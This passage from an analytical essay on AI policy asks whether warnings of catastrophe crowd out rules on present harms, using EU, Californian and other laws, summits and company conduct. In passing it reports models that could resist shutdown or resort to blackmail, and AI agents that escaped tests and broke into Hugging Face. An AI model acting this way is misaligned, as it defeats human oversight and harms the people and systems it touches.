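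The filing to investors strengthens Karpf's case. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) partly resolves the contradiction by asking for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. If a law bound every company, Anthropic could slow down without losing customers to its American competitors. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.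 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The 2023 policy had tried to name a test result that would lead Anthropic to that belief, but he names none in the opening part of the essay.

### Who pays researchers and campaigners

Researchers and campaign groups depend on donors, and donors mostly choose a kind of harm before they choose a recipient. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. That October ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme focused on AI's effects on work, democracy, education and culture. The two figures can't be used to tell which cause has more money, because one is for a single call for proposals and the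 other is a pooled commitment by many donors.

A single gift can also change the balance of funding. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins worth about $665 million. That is more than a thousand times the amount Ford gives DAIR each year, which is about $550,000. But DAIR has other donors and the Future of Life Institute works on more than AI, so these two unusual cases don't show how funding for the two movements compares overall.

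These arrangements reward staying with one cause more than they reward any particular time scale. A group funded to expose biased software would risk losing its grant if it switched to preventing human extinction, and so would a group that switched the other way. Grants are also short whatever the cause (Ford's 2023 grant to DAIR ran for two years), so even people whose work may produce benefits decades later have to show results soon.

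Academic careers probably favour problems that researchers can measure quickly. Researchers can test a hiring tool on a few thousand applications and publish within a year, but they can't study human extinction after it happens. Safety researchers have responded by studying smaller failures in existing models, which may be why Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found so many papers on practical problems such as noisy data. The claim about careers is an inference from what gets published, and confirming it would require data on who gets hired and promoted.

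Jobs at AI companies create a different incentive because they often come with shares. A safety researcher whose savings depend on her employer's value loses money if her warning lowers it. She may also be one of the few people with access to the most capable models, so some of the people who know the most about these models also have the most to lose by warning about them.

### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies?

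Critics often accuse companies of talking about distant catastrophe to avoid rules on what they do now. If the critics are right, we would expect companies to resist rules on present conduct but welcome rules on catastrophe, which would cost them little for years. We would also expect companies to stress the danger when they are raising money, and people with nothing to gain to be less likely to repeat the warnings.

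Companies' positions on bills only partly support the charge that they try to steer legislators towards harmless rules about the future. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk, according to documents that Time published the following year, by which time Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation. This fits the charge well. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a California bill that dealt specifically with catastrophes from the largest models, which they should have welcomed if the charge were right. Anthropic asked for amendments, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

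A simpler explanation is that most companies resist binding rules of any kind. Federal lobbying disclosures for 2024 are consistent with this. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported spending about $24 million. That was nearly ten times the combined spending of OpenAI (about $1.8 million) and Anthropic (about $0.7 million). The comparison is rough, since Meta also lobbies on social media, privacy and competition, and companies must disclose the subjects of their lobbying but not which side they took.

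Anthropic's IPO filing is a good test of whether talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because the company wrote it for prospective investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports another warning, that models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. Companies list such dangers partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of sincerity.

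The warnings are also weak evidence of marketing. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, finds that the filing mentions it only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. If fear of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to say more about it. The warnings may still help indirectly by making the product seem powerful, and the filing doesn't rule that out.

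Anthropic's filing also covers present harms. The New Republic quotes passages on child safety and on effects on mental health that "are not yet fully understood", and Hindustan Times reports a $200 million commitment to studying economic disruption. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. His complaint applies to both biased decisions and catastrophes, because a company has to tell investors about either only to the extent that it could affect the business.

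A subtler version of the charge is that warnings help the leading companies keep their lead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy before the share sale, and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. A slower pace would suit a company that is ahead. But Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run rival laboratories that Alberto considers behind, also supported the proposal. Supporting it required them to give up nothing, so their support is weaker evidence against the charge than a vote for a binding law would be. The headings of Amodei's proposed law include nothing specific to biased decisions or lost jobs, which gives the critics some support, though he was writing about frontier models and a separate law could cover those harms.

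The warnings of catastrophe are hard to explain as only a commercial strategy, because many of the people who give them have no stake in the AI companies or have given one up. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

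The critics can answer that a sincere warning may still benefit a company. If legislators spend a year on a bill about superintelligence that never passes, employers can keep using unaudited software, whatever the witnesses believed. Because this claim is about effects, evidence of motives can't settle it, and the record of legislation is a better test.

Suspicion of motives can also do harm. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment on how voters lose trust in disaster prevention when they know leaders can profit from it. The researchers suggest that people who oppose such policies may have a good reason, and that changing the institutions might win them over. Someone who distrusts Amodei because he sells AI could likewise accept the same frontier tests from an agency with no commercial interest in AI.

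### Institutions that represent the future

A few countries have created public bodies to speak for people who can't yet vote. The best-known example is in Wales, where the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Under the Act, a commissioner advises these bodies and reviews what they do. A body must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations and give reasons if it refuses to follow one. The commissioner can't fine the body or overturn its decision.

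The best-known case is a motorway around the city of Newport, which would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner opposed it, and the first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so he might have done the same without her. Researchers can't measure the office's effect from a handful of decisions like this one, because they can't observe what would have happened without a commissioner. The courts have added little force to the law. In a case about a school closure, a High Court judge described the law's duty as general and aspirational.

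Finland gives the task to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members draft parliament's reply to a report on the future that the government submits once each term, and they study the effects of new technology. They seldom handle bills, so their influence depends on persuading colleagues who do. In 2021 the committee questioned a program built on GPT-3, an early language model, about poverty and other global problems. The session demonstrated the technology more than it examined its harms.

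Stronger bodies have not always lasted. In 2001, Israel set up a commission for future generations that could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. When the first commissioner's five-year term ended, parliament did not appoint another. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations but merged the post into a general office a few years later. The politicians these bodies are meant to restrain can usually abolish them.

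A body of this kind would not automatically put frontier tests ahead of hiring audits. One of the goals in the Welsh law is a more equal society, which biased hiring software would set back. The British government, not the Welsh one, is responsible for employment law, and a law on frontier models would probably come from London too. The commissioner could ask a Welsh council how it checks its hiring software, but has no power to make an AI company test a model.

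## Laws and summits as a record of regulatory priorities

Legislation can partly test the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts lawmakers from present harms. If the claim is right, rules on biased decisions or abuse should stall where rules on frontier models advance, or at least start later and have weaker enforcers. Laws show priorities more clearly than speeches, in which politicians can promise to deal with every harm, because a law has to name the harm, set a date and specify who will enforce the duties.

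### The European Union's two timetables

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both near-term and long-term harms. Since August 2025, companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical disasters, hacking, manipulation, violations of basic rights and AI that escapes human control. During the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to the companies about compliance. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, examine models and order changes. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

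Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in early November, about agents that had escaped from tests. Companies must report such incidents, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Brussels had learned of some from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

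Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests. A case could be difficult to win because the Act has exemptions for research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

The Act's other main set of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, which are mostly ordinary tools whose errors or bias could damage people's health, safety or rights. The National Law Review lists software for employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its powers over frontier models, but an amendment a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment also gave makers of AI built into products such as medical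 devices until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

From August 2026, the Commission could fine a company for neglecting the risk that its model would help someone build a biological weapon, while the maker of biased hiring software had another sixteen months before its duties began. This is what we would expect if the distraction claim were true.

### Why the European Union delayed its high-risk rules

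In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave three reasons for the delay, none of them related to catastrophe. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, the national authorities that would supervise those companies were also late, and keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

The dates support the official reasons here, though such reasons can leave out the real ones. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amendment, is dated 19 November 2025, eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face and almost ten before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the alarm of 2026 can't have prompted it. The warnings of 2023 are harder to rule out as a remote cause, because legislators were still negotiating the original Act that year and may have spent time on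 frontier models that they could have spent preparing the other rules. But they kept the high-risk duties and gave them a firm date.

The frontier rules were also easier to start on time for administrative reasons, whichever harm legislators cared about more. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and a single office supervises them. The European Commission says most of these companies have signed a code of practice for managing the risks. High-risk systems come from many more companies in many industries, and supervising them requires authorities in 27 countries and standards that are still missing.

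The delay will last longer than sixteen months for some applicants. Hiring software already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could start selling a tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption is hard to reconcile with legislators' written statement that they did not want to reduce protection, although existing laws against discrimination still apply.

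The same amendment added a rule on a present harm. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI systems to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. General-purpose image generators can stay on sale if their makers take reasonable measures to prevent such use. Legislators called the images a form of sexual violence and said a ban was urgently needed.

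The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum company fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for frontier developers. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services.

So the same legislators postponed action on biased hiring software and hurried to act on fake nude images, while leaving the frontier rules alone. These two present harms differ in ways unrelated to catastrophic risk. The victim of a fake nude image usually knows what has happened, whereas few rejected applicants learn that the software was biased. Banning one kind of image also takes fewer technical standards than requiring hiring software to be fair.

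The two kinds of harm are more likely to compete for staff in enforcement. The amendment puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants, the office investigating its escaped agents would usually supervise that tool too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With a fixed staff, assigning inspectors to escaped agents leaves fewer for hiring cases. Nobody can observe this effect before December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin.

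The Commission is still preparing those duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes a draft form on which some users of high-risk systems will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before first use. The Commission published the draft in the same month it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents.

### California's bills from 2024 to 2026

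California's legislature has voted on both near-term and long-term AI harms every year since 2024. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to plan against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill did not "take into account whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments". He added that he had signed more than a dozen other bills on current risks, including deepfakes and threats to privacy.

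In 2024, California put present harms first, and its bill on catastrophic harms failed. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so a focus on present harms doesn't fully explain the bill's failure. He objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, which is an argument more about evidence than about timing.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require outside audits or an off switch. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million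 for each violation, equal to about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026.

The best Californian example for the distraction claim is Newsom's veto of SB 7, two weeks after he signed SB 53. SB 7 would have made employers tell workers about automated decisions and stopped them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Newsom's stated objection was that the duty to notify workers was too broad. On the day of the veto, he also signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and the state's privacy agency had adopted its rules on automated decisions that July. These actions weaken the inference, drawn from the two bills alone, that California put catastrophic risk ahead of near-term harms.

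In 2026 California passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone, a subject SB 7 had addressed, and another on AI auditors, who could in principle check either a frontier developer's safety plan or an employer's software. If SB 53 did displace protection for workers, much of that effect lasted only a year.

Tokson and colleagues warned in 2024 that political momentum for regulation was unlikely if its supporters couldn't agree on why AI is dangerous. California's supporters of regulation never agreed, but the state still passed laws on both near-term and long-term harms. This doesn't refute the warning, because the state might have passed stronger laws if supporters had been more united.

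### Other states and the White House

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (2026). Illinois has also taken up AI regulation in SB 315.

Bills on both kinds of harm have also met the same opponents. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by software that makes important decisions, such as whom to hire. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil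 liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

Utah's frontier bill, HB 286, which failed the same year, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and plans to protect children who use popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it without dissent, but it failed in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, like the president.

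The same administration helped to weaken Colorado's law against discrimination and to stop Utah's bill on frontier models. If concern about catastrophe had held back Colorado's law, Utah's bill should have met less resistance. The two cases fit better with a contest between supporters and opponents of regulation, since the earlier record of company lobbying also shows opponents resisting both kinds of rules.

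Technology trade groups don't always succeed in blocking AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May, but he signed it.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development" (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord deals with advanced AI, but it is poor evidence that Washington has put catastrophic risks first, because it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court.

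### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can also pre-empt state laws, by replacing them with a federal rule or forbidding them altogether, but it had not done so by December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge such laws, and cut some broadband funding for states whose laws his administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, and opponents deny that the president or the commission can cancel a state law.

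The main bill in the House of Representatives would affect near-term and long-term harms very differently. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated in June. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still make rules for businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

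As introduced, the bill would therefore have threatened laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, replacing state duties on catastrophe with federal ones, while leaving states free to regulate employers who use hiring software. Trahan has since proposed to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audits for recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could still veto what they pass.

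Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker, wants to leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and give catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Separate budgets could then pay for the hiring audit and the frontier tests, so a regulator would no longer have to choose between them when spending the same $100 million.

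The industry's case for a single national rule is mostly about money. Its trade association estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers only the federal budget, so it excludes any discrimination, fraud or catastrophe that the state laws would have prevented.

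### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four large international summits on AI since 2023, and the declarations show how their priorities changed. The declarations created no legal duties.

Britain called the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, together with the European Union, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also wrote that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention, but they focused their joint research programme on frontier AI.

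In a speech in London on the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris accepted that AI might endanger humanity and said that this demanded global action. She then described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not "existential" for them.

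Harris used "existential" to mean a disaster for one person's life, whereas the usual definition concerns the future of humanity. Using one word for both hides the difference in the number of people affected, which makes them harder to compare. But Harris was also making a claim about justice, that a harm can be total for its victim even if it is small for the world. No one could answer that claim with a discount rate or a forecast. She wanted governments to deal with the whole range of dangers.

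In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that addressed both long-term and near-term harms. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending the protections against both kinds of harm.

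The leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024 listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals. Catastrophic risks were still prominent, and ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone obtain biological or chemical weapons or evades human control. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Less than two years later, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its own commitment to pause.

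France named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered poorer countries' access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke about opportunity. The British government complained that the statement did not address national security enough.

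The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 went further in the same direction. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. Only one of its seven themes, secure and trusted AI, is mainly about danger. The others include economic growth, science, skills and wider access to computing power.

If concern about catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention as catastrophe moved down the summit agenda. They received a little more in Paris, where jobs and the environment were given more space than at Bletchley. But no summit produced an enforceable rule against biased decisions, and by 2026 the main subject was economic opportunity. The comparison is rough, because each host chose its own theme and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris.

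### African governments' priorities

Many African governments put economic development ahead of addressing either kind of AI harm. Iluobe and Selvan examined 35 speeches and statements from ten African countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They graded each document on how much weight it gave to development and to safety.

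All thirteen countries' strategies received the highest grade for development. For safety, only Nigeria and Morocco received the highest grade, and six countries received the lowest. The safety concerns in the strategies were mostly present harms, such as disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. Governments said little about increasingly capable frontier models or the concentration of power in a few foreign companies.

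These results count against the distraction claim. Nearly half the strategies give present harms little weight, but catastrophe hardly features in the documents, so concern about it can't be the reason. However, the grades depend on two people's reading, and a government can publish a strategy without carrying it out. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its speeches received the lowest grade.

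One explanation is that a government short of money for electricity, schools and clinics reasonably treats AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete, because some of the harms have already occurred. For example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. Iluobe and Selvan also argue that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

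Poorer countries have little say over the most capable models. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. African regulators could audit hiring software at home, but they would probably have to rely on foreign governments and companies to test frontier models. Their priorities depend on what they have the power to do, as well as on which harm they think is worse.

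### The measures compared

| Measure | Main harm it addresses | Start of duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most advanced models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to rights | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | AI Office |
| EU high-risk rules | Bias and errors in hiring, credit, policing and products | December 2027 and August 2028, after delays | National authorities and AI Office |
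| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | Sexual abuse | December 2026 | National authorities and AI Office |
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties and major cyberattacks | Never (vetoed in 2024) | None |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | January 2026 | Attorney general |
| California SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | Never (vetoed in 2025) | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | January 2027 | State authorities |
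| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Discrimination | Replaced by a weaker law in May 2026 | Attorney general |
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophic risks and harm to children | Never (failed in 2026) | None |
| White House accord | Dangers of advanced AI | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None |
| Declarations at Bletchley and Seoul | Mainly severe risks from frontier AI | No legal duties | None |
| Declarations at Paris and Delhi | Mainly unequal access to AI's benefits | No legal duties | None |

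The table shows that one jurisdiction can have rules on both kinds of harm. The European Union and California have each adopted both since 2023, and each has also delayed or rejected rules on present harms. The European delay is easy to see because the high-risk duties already had a start date. Neither the reasons for the delay nor its timing suggests that fear of catastrophe caused it.

The table can't show what legislators would have passed if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Newsom might have signed SB 7 in 2025, or there might have been less support for any AI law. By the trade association's count, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, but the count doesn't explain why the others failed. To find out whether warnings of catastrophe played a part, researchers would need to know how legislators and their staff divided their time, or to compare otherwise similar legislatures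 whose members differ in how much they worry about extinction. Even a full list of failed bills would leave out those never drafted, such as a bill on hiring software that a legislator didn't write because she was busy with frontier models.
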